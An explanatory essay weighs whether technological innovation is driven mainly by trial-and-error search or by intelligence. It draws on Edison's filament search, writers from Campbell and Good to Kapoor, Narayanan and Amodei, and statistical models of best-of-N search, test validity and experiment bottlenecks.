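# Trial-and-Error Selection or General Intelligence: What Drives Technological Innovation

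## The claim, its rival and the terms of the dispute

Technological innovation means making new tools, materials and methods and improving old ones. Economists, inventors and AI researchers disagree about what drives it. On one view, technology advances mainly by trial and error. People try many variants, keep what works and build on it, so the pace depends on how many variants they can try and how well they can test them. If so, narrow or only moderately capable AI systems could speed up innovation without anything like general intelligence. On the rival view, the pace depends on intelligence, because a better mind needs fewer trials. A machine that reasoned better than people across most subjects would then matter far more than additional trials.

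Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament is the usual illustration of trial and error. In 1879, Edison and his staff at Menlo Park, New Jersey, made a workable lamp with carbonised cotton thread, then looked for a more durable material. Edison later recalled testing at least 6,000 kinds of plant matter. His lamps used bamboo for most of the 1880s.

Nikola Tesla, who came from Paris in 1884 to work for Thomas Edison on motors and generators, thought Edison's trial-and-error method wasteful. When Edison died in October 1931, a newspaper printed Tesla's recollections, which Tesla Universe's *Tesla Says Edison Was an Empiricist* reproduces. Tesla said Edison would write out the combinations and permutations of a few known elements and test them one after another until he had a clue. If Edison had to find a needle in a haystack, Tesla said, he would examine every straw without stopping to reason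 where the needle was likely to be. Tesla thought a little theory and calculation would have saved him 90 per cent of the labour. The popular version of the remark, which Tesla Universe's *Nikola Tesla Quote #14* dates to 19 October 1931, combines two passages and omits Tesla's qualifications. He wrote that he was "almost sorry" to watch, and only "at first", and he also called the amount Edison achieved "little short of a miracle".

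Edison had encouraged this picture of himself. The Spectator (1931) recalled his definition of genius as two per cent inspiration and ninety-eight per cent perspiration, but added that in his own case the share of inspiration might have been higher. The work on the filament supports that. Edison and Francis Upton, a mathematician on his staff, worked out early on that they needed a filament with high resistance. A lamp of resistance R that consumes power P draws a current I = √(P/R), and supply wires of resistance r waste I²r = Pr/R. Doubling the lamp's resistance therefore halves the waste, or allows wires with half the copper for the same waste, and copper was a large part of the cost of a lighting network. The historian Thomas Hughes, in *Networks of Power* (1983), treats this calculation as central to the invention. It ruled out the low-resistance lamps that rivals were building. But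 no theory of 1880 could predict which plant fibre would char into the longest-lived thread, so the laboratory had to find out by burning lamps.

Tesla's 90 per cent is an impression he recalled after nearly fifty years, not a figure based on a count of trials, and he arrived after the main filament search. If the figure is right, theory would make an inventor ten times as quick by removing nine trials in ten, but the inventor would still have to run the rest.

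### The loop and its guidance

Trial-and-error search means producing variants, testing them, keeping the better ones and starting again from those. A proposal is a variant to be tested, whether it arises by chance or comes from a person or a machine. A test is whatever scores the proposal, such as an experiment, a simulation, a market or a proof checker, which is a program that verifies a mathematical argument line by line. Selection keeps some of the tested proposals and discards the rest, and copying carries the survivors into the next round. Without copying, a workshop that finds a good alloy may lose it when the smith dies, and the next smith has to start from the old one.

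The search space is the set of all variants that a search could propose, and it grows quickly. Twenty ingredients taken three at a time make 1,140 mixtures, and with ten possible amounts of each ingredient there are more than a million. Nobody tests that many one by one, so almost every real search relies on guidance, meaning anything that makes proposals better than random ones.

Tests also take anywhere from seconds to years, and they vary in predictive validity, which is how closely a test's scores match performance in real use (researchers often express it as a correlation). A lamp that burns for a thousand hours on a bench will probably do the same in a hallway. Other tests are badly misleading. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on how fast AI can change the economy, describes a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical-software company Epic. The tool seemed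 accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the validation data had contained the answer. A field faces an experiment bottleneck when the time and cost of tests hold it back more than the time and cost of thinking.

*Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, is the best-known general statement of the loop. Campbell required a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected ones. He called a variation blind when the searcher does not know in advance which trial will succeed, so that a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one, and a trial that follows a failure does not correct it. Blind variation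 does not have to be random, since working through Edison's list from top to bottom is orderly but still blind.

Campbell also made a much bolder claim, that every real gain in knowledge ultimately comes from blind variation and selection. He argued that shortcuts such as eyesight, memory and reasoning save trials, but that earlier rounds of the same process produced them and that they still rely on blind variation at some level. If so, theory is the stored result of old trials, and the two sides of this dispute are describing one process. That may well be true of how knowledge originates, but it settles little about how fast innovation happens, since a chemist who has the periodic table needs fewer trials than one who lacks it, wherever the table came from. The claim that thought contains hidden blind trials is also hard to refute, because nobody can count them.

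Guidance comes in degrees, and blind variation has the least. A searcher who starts each round from the last success does better. In evolutionary search, a computer keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by altering the best, so the starting points are guided even if the alterations are blind. Experience adds hunches about which changes tend to help. Theory can rule out whole regions of the search space without a test, as the resistance calculation did for Edison. A trained model learns from past results which proposals are likely to score well, though it may not contain anything a person would recognise as a theory. Guidance can also apply to the choice of tests. Research taste, for instance, is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

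General intelligence, the ability of a person or machine to reason and learn well across most subjects, is one source of guidance. Narrow AI, which is trained for one kind of task such as predicting protein structures, is another. Both sides agree that inventors think and test, but they disagree about how much more innovation would result from more of each.

### Three readings of "drives"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "drives." "Selection drives innovation" can mean that most past progress came from people trying things and keeping what worked. It can also mean that progress in some field is now limited by testing rather than by ideas, or that more intelligence would add little.

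These questions can have different answers for a single technology. Suppose biologists work out the mechanism of a disease and chemists design a molecule to match. That drug came mostly from theory, but clinical trials may still be the main limit on progress now, because they take years whoever designed the molecule. Additional intelligence could still be very valuable if it picked molecules that failed less often, since each failure avoided would save a trial.

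Writers on both sides use evidence for one reading to support another. Smiths improved steel for centuries without chemistry, but that is little evidence of how much chemistry would have helped them. Similarly, a discovery by one brilliant person does not show that ten more such people would have made ten more discoveries. The cultural niche hypothesis in anthropology, which holds that groups improve tools by copying success without understanding it, is relevant to history. A record of how a laboratory spends its weeks is relevant to the present limit. The margin is the hardest of these to observe and matters most for AI, because it concerns what would happen if additional minds were put to work.

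### The case for selection

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes innovation as mostly many small steps, with a few bigger ones now and then. His example is the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Its speed and energy efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total rise. Hanson adds that citations to research papers follow much the same distribution in every field, and that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. He accepts that there are big ideas, but says each needs many small complementary insights before it works, which evens out the pace of innovation.

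Hanson argues that most of the value in tools lies in the specific ones, and that intelligence is probably also a large collection of not-fully-general tools. He expects minds to resemble organisms and industries, which advance through masses of detail, rather than academic subjects, which boil down to simple essences. If he is right, no single insight into "intelligence" will unlock everything else. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw examples of one big innovation transforming a system's performance, or evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

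The smooth locomotive curve is decent evidence that past steps were small, but weaker evidence about the rest of the dispute. Those steps could have come from a mechanic's guesses or an engineer's calculations, since a field rich in theory can also advance by small steps. Citations measure attention more than usefulness. Hanson's forecast in the same interview, that human-level AI was at least a century away, now looks much too long, but his point about step sizes does not depend on it.

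In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that greater intelligence cannot remove the time that experiments take. He criticised a scenario in which a machine smarter than people absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding a few hours later, orders some proteins by courier and has working nanotechnology within days. He called the belief behind it, that intelligence alone solves problems, "thinkism". Kelly argued that no one could discover how cells age by reading the entire scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature does not contain the necessary facts. Experiments would have to supply them, and a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He accepted that simulations help, but said that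 people must check them against the real thing, which also takes time.

Kelly conceded more than his title suggests. He thought machines smarter than people quite possible before 2045, and expected them to speed up science and ask questions that no human would. His argument rules out instant results, but he gave no figure for how much faster than today discovery might go. His protein example also looks weaker now, because by 2020 AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, had learned to predict most protein structures accurately. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over five decades. Once those results existed, a good enough learner could do without a great many further experiments.

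Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the limits lie entirely outside the machine. They separate the invention of AI methods, the building of applications, adoption by users and diffusion through the economy, and find speed limits at every stage. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the system, but this took more than two decades because safety restricted how far each round could expand on the last. Much knowledge inside organisations is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so this cycle may have to run separately in each sector or even each firm. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of those can be run.

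The essay's historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures, and the gains came when factory owners rearranged whole buildings around the production line. This is good evidence that technologies spread slowly, but weaker evidence about how fast people can invent them. The parts of the essay most relevant to the dispute about innovation are those on experiments and feedback from use, where slow testing delays the design itself.

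The same essay describes another limit, irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is because the outcome is partly random. Kapoor and Narayanan expect relatively few real-world mental tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* draws on the theory of prediction to reach a compatible conclusion, that some domains, including the behaviour of a human brain, have ceilings, and that unbounded cognitive ability would not bring unbounded skill in the world.

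### The case for intelligence

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument for the intelligence side in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

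The argument is short because it treats design as thought alone, with no prototypes to build or tests to wait for, and because it assumes that gains hold up from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation's gain is a constant f times the previous one, a first gain of g leads to a total of g + fg + f²g + …, which equals g/(1 − f) when f is below 1. The whole explosion then amounts to twice the first gain if f is one half, while the sum has no limit if f is 1 or above. Good offered no evidence about f, and much of the later debate concerns its value.

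In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge explained why thinking should be such an advantage. Natural selection runs its trials in the world itself, and each one takes a lifetime. Animals mostly adapt no faster than this process allows. People can run "what if" trials on a model of the world in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge expected machines that ran such trials much faster still to open a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

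Vinge's account agrees with Campbell's in keeping trial and error, but moves it inside the head. Intelligence allows a test to take a moment's thought instead of an organism's life. However, a mental test predicts only as well as the model behind it. An engineer can reject a bridge design on paper because mechanics is reliable. A pharmacologist cannot reject a drug for its side effects this way, because models of the liver are poor, and thinking faster does not make their predictions more accurate.

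Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated these questions at length with Hanson in 2008, looked for evidence in human evolution. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the returns a mind gets from using its abilities to improve those abilities. Human brains are three to four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages split only several million years ago. Natural selection, which cannot plan, kept producing improvements over that period, and the later ones did not take vastly longer. The practical results range from stone axes to spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that returns to better cognition did not fall steeply anywhere in the range evolution covered.

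Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. He told AI Impacts that the literature on human uniqueness suggests several modest improvements to the brain gave people language and cultural evolution, with no clear change of architecture. Once people could copy one another well, improvements made by thousands of people could accumulate. On this reading, accumulated trials explain most of the progress from axe to spacecraft, and individual brains explain much less. Both accounts fit the fossils. Both also imply that chimpanzees could not build a spacecraft however many trials they had, so some minimum of intelligence was necessary, but what drives innovation above that minimum remains an open question.

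Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a separate point about how much a mind can learn from a single observation. He suggested that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the favourite. The example is extravagant, but the number of experiments needed to answer a question does depend partly on who interprets them. An experiment with two possible outcomes yields at most one bit of information. Singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes about twenty such experiments if each rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, compared with half a million on average for someone who checks them one at a time. Where experiments that halve the possibilities exist, good reasoning can avoid almost all of that extra testing, but it cannot eliminate the need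 for new experiments except by drawing on the results of earlier ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged this sort of limit in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays fixed. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence, and listed what limits it when it is plentiful. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own speeds. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic and therefore hard to predict. Laws, habits and protections for patients slow progress, and physical laws make some things impossible.

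Amodei still predicted 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argued that intelligence finds ways around its bottlenecks over time, for example by designing experiments in a dish that replace experiments on animals. His main evidence was that a very small number of discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, that the same people often make several of them, and that some could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s of the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned them into a tool for editing genes. This evidence is suggestive, but Amodei heads a company that sells AI, and the delay has more than one explanation. Biologists may have lacked the idea, but they may also have lacked cheap DNA sequencing and other techniques that made it useful.

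### Where the two sides answer each other

Kelly expected acceleration and Amodei accepts that experiments take time, so they disagree about how much progress will speed up. If tests take up a share s of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest, then thinking k times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/k). When tests take half the time, even infinitely fast thought only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain requires tests to take no more than a tenth of the time. Experiments in biology presumably take far more than that, so Amodei's prediction depends on better thinking making experiments fewer, shorter or more informative. An objection to the prediction has to address whether better thinking can do this, which the slow growth of cells doesn't settle.

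Kapoor and Narayanan have had their sharpest exchange with Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna did not select for forecasting elections, so people have no reason to think they are close to the best possible score. The two computer scientists replied in their own newsletter, AI as Normal Technology (2025), that they had meant people using polls, statistics and now AI, not biological ability. They added that the irreducible error is not fixed, because better polls lower it. But they denied that forecasting resembles chess, where computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage.

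That reply clarifies the claim but makes it harder to test. If people may use AI as a tool, better AI raises their scores along with the machines', so it is hard to set up a contest that machines would win outright. The original prediction was about people with "simple automated tools", which is a fairer baseline. Measurements so far are consistent with either opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues in which the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for films. Perhaps the simple models were already near the limit. Alexander points out that the percentages are differences in root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a miss, and not the share of predictions that were correct. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that forecasting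 still has room to improve.

On Good's intelligence explosion the disagreement is plainer. Kapoor and Narayanan hold, in AI as Normal Technology, that machines which improve their own design will not reach superintelligence that way, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the machine and no redesign removes them. Defenders of the intelligence view answer that slow beginnings prove little. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct reply to the two, accepts that the effects of AI *AI is Not Normal Technology*

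 describes may well arrive gradually at first, but rejects the step from there to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence: the exchange of 2026

In 2026 the economist Noah Smith described a new puzzle for this debate in his newsletter, Noahpinion. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, and Smith was ready to say that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Yet employment had barely changed, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blamed bottlenecks such as governance, while others suspected that intelligence itself does less to drive innovation than people had assumed.

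François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine intelligence, proposed in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into usable knowledge, and such a ratio has a best possible value. People picture it instead as a quantity like height, which can always increase. Improving the ratio is like making a ball rounder, because a ball that is already very round has little room to improve. Machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but Chollet thinks people can get most of these from external tools. The existence of a bound is easy to accept, since no learner can extract more information than its data contain, but the ball analogy does not show how close people are to it.

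The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes at length, argues that the supply of facts limits what reasoning can do. People know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In coding, mathematics and most administrative work, the gaps are smooth and answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner can be close to godlike. But most of what matters, according to Sosin, comes from complex systems where the gaps are less smooth, and there a smarter reasoner produces no new facts. This is Kelly's objection to thinkism, but Sosin usefully adds a description of where thinkism works, which includes mathematics, where the Jacobian conjecture was settled.

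Smith adds that more facts may not help either. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error grows until it swamps the forecast. If the error doubles every day, an instrument a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only about ten days, and the next ten days require another thousandfold improvement. Smith does not claim to know whether people are already near the useful limit of intelligence, but he argues that machines could raise productivity enormously even if they are. One reason is that a firm can build more data centres to run more copies of an AI, but it cannot copy people.

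Smith's factory example comes closest to the claim about selection. The German firm Zeiss polishes mirrors for chipmaking machines so finely that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be one millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody can write down how this is done, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths built up a similar stock of tricks over four decades. If a rival refiner put sensors throughout its plant and gave its workers recording glasses and gloves, an AI could combine the data and suggest small changes to the process. Many would fail, but the plant would adopt those that worked and begin another round. Smith holds that this depends on handling large amounts of data quickly, not on raw intelligence.

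Smith's thought experiment clearly describes how moderately capable AI could speed up trial and error, but he reports no plant that has done it. Two parts of the loop need more attention than he gives them. The AI's suggestions must be better than random ones, so it needs some guidance, even if that is only a pattern in the sensor data. The plant must also run each trial. If a batch takes a week to refine and measure, faster software does not shorten the week, though it may extract more information from each batch or compare many production lines at once. Kapoor and Narayanan had cited the same tacit knowledge as a reason for slow progress, since every organisation would have to learn its own. Smith's proposal would make that learning easier, and tests in a few instrumented factories could show by how much.

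Smith lastly suggests that there are "cloud laws", regularities that technology can exploit but that are too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. His main example is human language. Researchers spent decades looking for its simple principles with little success, and then language models learned to produce it fluently. If plasmas or economies also follow cloud laws, AI could control them without anyone first finding a theory. Smith concludes that Chollet would then be wrong, because people in groups can share only what they can convey in conversation, while a machine can work with the whole pattern at once. Nobody yet knows how much of the world follows cloud laws. Where they apply, a trained model would do the job that theory did for Edison and Upton, but without the understanding that usually comes with theory.

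### Narrow AI, general AI and language models

The claim that narrow AI can drive innovation was easier to state when AI systems were obviously narrow. AlphaZero played board games, and AlphaFold predicted protein structures. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can write prose, programs and proofs, and switch between them on request. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task and widens the range of tasks computers can do. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with training examples. Language models then made a translation program, once a large project, almost trivial to build.

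A general system can be much better at some tasks than at others. Noahpinion calls the abilities of AI "spiky" because they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. People can also use a general system for a narrow job. For example, an engineer may ask a language model for ten thousand versions of a program, run them all automatically and keep the fastest. This is trial-and-error search, but the versions come from a model trained on a large share of what programmers have written. Examining the finished program would not settle whether to credit the ten thousand trials, as the selection side could, or the quality of the model's guesses, as the intelligence side could.

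An experiment can separate the effects of trial and error from those of intelligence if it changes one part of the loop of proposing and testing and holds the rest fixed. For example, researchers could give a weaker model the same test as a stronger one but ten times as many trials. If the weaker model catches up, extra trials can substitute for better guesses on that problem, and the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources. If it never catches up, however many trials it gets, the stronger model was proposing solutions that the weaker one could not find.

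## What more trials, better guesses and better tests are each worth

Whether ten times as many trials can make up for a weaker model depends on how fast the best result improves as trials accumulate. In a simple statistical model, each proposal is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and we test N proposals and keep the best. More trials increase N, guidance shifts the distribution so that a typical draw is better, and a better test makes it more likely that the top-scoring proposal is actually good. The statistical model leaves out much of what happens in a laboratory, such as building on last month's success, but it lets us compare all three improvements by the number of trials each is worth.

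### The best of N draws

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. The expected best of N trials, in standard deviations above the average, is N∫xΦ(x)^(N−1)φ(x)dx, where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. This is a case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). Evaluating it numerically gives 1.54 for the best of 10 trials, 2.51 for the best of 100 and 3.85 for the best of 10,000. For very large N the best grows as √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm, so squaring the number of trials multiplies the best by only about √2. This approximation is too high at 100 and 10,000 trials, where it gives 3.03 and 4.29.

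Part of the slowness comes from records becoming rarer as draws accumulate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that after K independent draws from any smooth distribution, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K. The size of each new record, by contrast, depends on the distribution's tail, where the rare, very good draws lie.

With an exponential tail, each equal step up in quality cuts the chance of a trial that good by the same factor, and the quality of the best of N trials grows as ln N. With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding quality x falls as x^(−a), and the best grows as N^(1/a). When a is small, very large successes are fairly common. If a is 3, running a thousand times as many trials makes the best one ten times as good, a far larger gain than a bell curve would give.

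*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses these growth rates to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In Kortum's model, researchers draw production techniques at random, and breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances. If the tail is Pareto with exponent a and the number of draws grows by g per cent a year, the best technique improves by about g/a per cent a year, so steady progress requires more and more trials.

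Jones shows that steady growth doesn't require a Pareto tail. Draws from a normal distribution also produce it if their number rises fast enough, and combining ingredients can make it rise that fast. If a recipe can include or omit each of m ingredients, there are 2^m possible recipes, so 20 ingredients make about a million and 40 make about a trillion. That increase raises the best recipe from about 4.9 standard deviations above average to about 7.1. But somebody has to find the best recipe, and no laboratory can test a trillion. Jones recalls that when Paul Romer presented this kind of arithmetic at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". If combinations do drive growth, something must be discarding nearly all of them untested.

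### What better guesses are worth

Guidance that raises the average proposal by one standard deviation raises the best by the same amount. With 100 normal draws, the expected best rises from 2.51 to 3.51 standard deviations above the unguided average. An unguided search needs about 2,600 draws to match that, or 26 times as many. With 10,000 guided draws, an unguided search needs about 95 times as many. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for checking these figures, in which the expected best of N draws is approximately (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴. The multiple grows because the bell curve thins out faster further above the average. About one draw in 160 exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, but only one in 4,300 exceeds 3.5.

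A full standard deviation is a lot of guidance, since a typical guided proposal then beats 84 per cent of unguided ones. How many trials it replaces also depends heavily on the tail:

| Distribution | Best of 100 (standard deviations above average) | Best of 10,000 | Trials that a one-deviation lift is worth, at N = 100 | The same, at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 | 3.85 | 26 times as many | 95 times |
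| Exponential | 4.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 5.5 | 32 | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |

Good guesses can therefore replace huge numbers of trials when quality follows a bell curve. When a few successes are far more valuable than the rest, raising the average hardly matters and the number of trials matters more. But guidance may do more than raise the average. If it doubled the value of every proposal in the Pareto case, it would be worth eight (2³) times as many trials at any N.

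It can also widen the range of proposals. Doubling the standard deviation of 100 normal draws raises the expected best from 2.5 to 5. An unguided search would need about two million draws to reach that level. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, for example, collected 15,000 rice varieties, which gave breeders far more variation to draw on (Evenson and Kislev 1976, *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*).

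Their main case is sugarcane in Barbados, one of the few cases with a count of trials. Breeders at first crossed plants at random and selected the best seedlings. In 1929 the station also began crossing chosen parents to strengthen particular traits. Between 1929 and 1939 the older programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each commercially successful variety. Directed crossing needed about 1,800 each for its first five successes and 2,700 each for the next nine. Knowing which parents to cross therefore saved about 80 to 86 per cent of the trials, close to the 90 per cent that Tesla thought theory would have saved Edison. If seedling quality followed a bell curve with the same spread in both programmes, directed crossing raised average seedling quality by only about half a standard deviation.

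In Evenson and Kislev's model, if the distribution never changes, each improvement makes the next less likely, until a trial costs more than its expected return and research stops. If basic research raises the average at a steady rate, technology eventually improves at that same rate. Running more trials each year keeps breeders further ahead of the average draw but does not change the long-run pace. This result favours guidance, but it assumes that basic research advances independently of practical trials. If theory comes largely out of those trials, as some defenders of trial and error believe, more trials could raise the long-run pace as well.

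### Imperfect tests

So far the test has measured quality exactly, but real tests add error. Let r be a test's predictive validity, the correlation between its scores and true quality. If scores and true quality both follow bell curves, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true quality rz standard deviations above average. The expected quality of the winner is therefore r times the expected best score, with both measured in standard deviations above average.

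If one laboratory tests 100 candidates with r = 0.8 and another tests 10,000 with r = 0.5, the first can expect a winner 0.8 × 2.51 = 2.01 standard deviations above average, and the second 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93. The second would need to test about 19,000 candidates to match the first. In medicine, where cells and animals stand in for patients, improving r may well do more than testing more candidates.

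A poor test also makes guidance more valuable relative to extra trials. If guidance raises the average true quality by one standard deviation, the winner improves by one standard deviation however poor the test is. Extra trials help only to the extent that the test can identify better candidates. At r = 0.5, they must raise the best test score by two standard deviations to match that gain. Starting from 100 trials, this takes about 1,700 times as many, compared with 26 times under a perfect test.

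The formula tends to overstate the gains from very large searches, because it assumes that the relation between score and quality holds at the extremes. If large errors are more common than large differences in quality, a bigger search increasingly selects candidates whose scores are high because of error. For example, the top score among a million candidates may come from a faulty instrument.

### Time

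If experiments take 80 per cent of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 1.25 times as fast. This follows from the speed-up formula 1/(s + (1 − s)/k), with s = 0.8 and k infinite.

This changes if better thinking also reduces the number of trials. Suppose the project needs only one trial for every m it needed before, and runs them one after another. The speed-up becomes 1/(s/m + (1 − s)/k). If theory eliminates nine trials in ten, as Tesla supposed, m is 10. The project then goes 3.6 times as fast with no change in the speed of thought, and 12.5 times as fast if thought takes no time. With the trials taking a tenth as long, thinking takes up most of the remaining time, so speeding it up helps much more than it did before.

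The two sides disagree about m. Amodei's forecast for biology requires a large m or shorter experiments, and tests in biology are slow and often poor.

The same arithmetic appears in forecasts for the whole economy. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports a recent calculation by Jones that automating all mental work without limit would raise output by only 50 per cent. Mental work makes up about a third of the economy, so output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. A simulation by Jones and Christopher Tonetti puts output just 4 per cent above its previous path after 20 years of automation and 19 per cent above it after 40, although growth eventually accelerates. The 50 per cent calculation holds the other two thirds of the economy fixed, just as the 1.25 calculation holds the number of experiments fixed.

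### Taleb's case for trial and error

Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2012), in *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, makes the best-known mathematical argument for tinkering. Taleb, a former options trader, compares a trial to a financial option because whoever runs it can keep the result but doesn't have to. For example, a cook adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change or throws it out. If x is the gain or loss from the change, the cook's payoff is max(x, 0), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise.

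That payoff is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality, 1906), so E[max(x, 0)] ≥ max(E[x], 0). Taleb calls the difference the convexity bias, and it grows with uncertainty. Suppose changes follow a bell curve and the average change makes things worse by 1 unit. With a standard deviation of 1, the option to discard failures still makes each trial worth 0.08 units on average. With a standard deviation of 2, each trial is worth 0.40 units, nearly five times as much, even though the average change is just as bad.

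Taleb concludes that under enough uncertainty, improving the payoff is worth more than learning what one is looking for. He recommends making trials cheap, running as many as possible and spreading money evenly over them. He also believes that research payoffs have very heavy tails, with one trial in a thousand sometimes producing half the total gains. If he is right, the number of trials matters nearly as much as it could. A Pareto distribution with a tail that heavy has an exponent of about 1.1, so ten times as many trials would make the best result about eight times as good.

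The argument that convexity beats knowledge is much weaker than the argument for convexity, because a knowledgeable person can discard failures too. In the talk *Trial With Small Error* (2013), Taleb describes a simulation in which someone with convexity but no idea where he is going does far better than someone who knows where he is going but has no convexity. Suppose knowledge raises the average change from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation is 1 with or without it. Each trial is then worth an average of 0.40 to a tinkerer who lacks knowledge but can discard failures, 1 to an expert who cannot discard them, and 1.08 to an expert who can. The tinkerer beats the first expert only when the standard deviation is more than about 2.5 times the advantage that knowledge gives, and never beats the second.

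The payoff max(x, 0) also assumes that failures cause no loss and that the searcher can recognise them. Taleb accepts the first condition. He notes that errors crash planes, and in the talk he says that "trial and error" is a misnomer for trial with small error. If each trial in the first hummus example reduced the payoff by 0.1 units, the 0.08 gain would become a loss. Taleb also requires the searcher to choose rationally among the results, which takes a reliable test. When the average change is zero and the cook keeps whatever scores well, the gain is proportional to r, so tinkering achieves nothing at r = 0. His argument therefore suits kitchens and software better than bridges or new medicines, at least until someone finds a cheap and accurate way to test those.

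### AI as a way of ordering the tests

Real searchers test their most promising proposals first, whereas taking the best of N treats every proposal in a batch as equally promising. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models how AI might help searchers prioritize their tests. The model is designed for narrow predictive systems, which search a fixed space such as the set of possible drug molecules.

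A predictive model, which may be a theory, a chemist's intuition or an AI, gives each candidate a probability q of success. The innovator ranks the candidates by q and tests down the list, stopping at the first success or when q falls below the cost of a test divided by the value of the prize. The probability that the first z tests all fail is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z), which can be used to calculate the search's chance of success and the expected number of tests.

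Suppose one molecule in a thousand works and the innovator has no idea which. A hundred tests then have a 9.5 per cent chance of finding one. Now suppose an AI picks out 100 molecules that each have a 5 per cent chance of working. Testing them one at a time until one works succeeds 99.4 per cent of the time and takes about 20 tests on average. If a test costs 1 per cent of the prize, only the second search is worth starting. Better prediction can therefore reduce the number of tests a search needs, but it can also increase the total amount of testing by making more searches worth paying for.

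Jones's approach depends on evaluating every recipe in an enormous set. Agrawal and colleagues contrast it with their own, which explains how a searcher can avoid doing so. Taleb would like their conclusion that, when two candidates have the same expected value, the searcher should first test the one with the smaller chance of success and the bigger prize, because a success ends the search and a failure uses up only one test.

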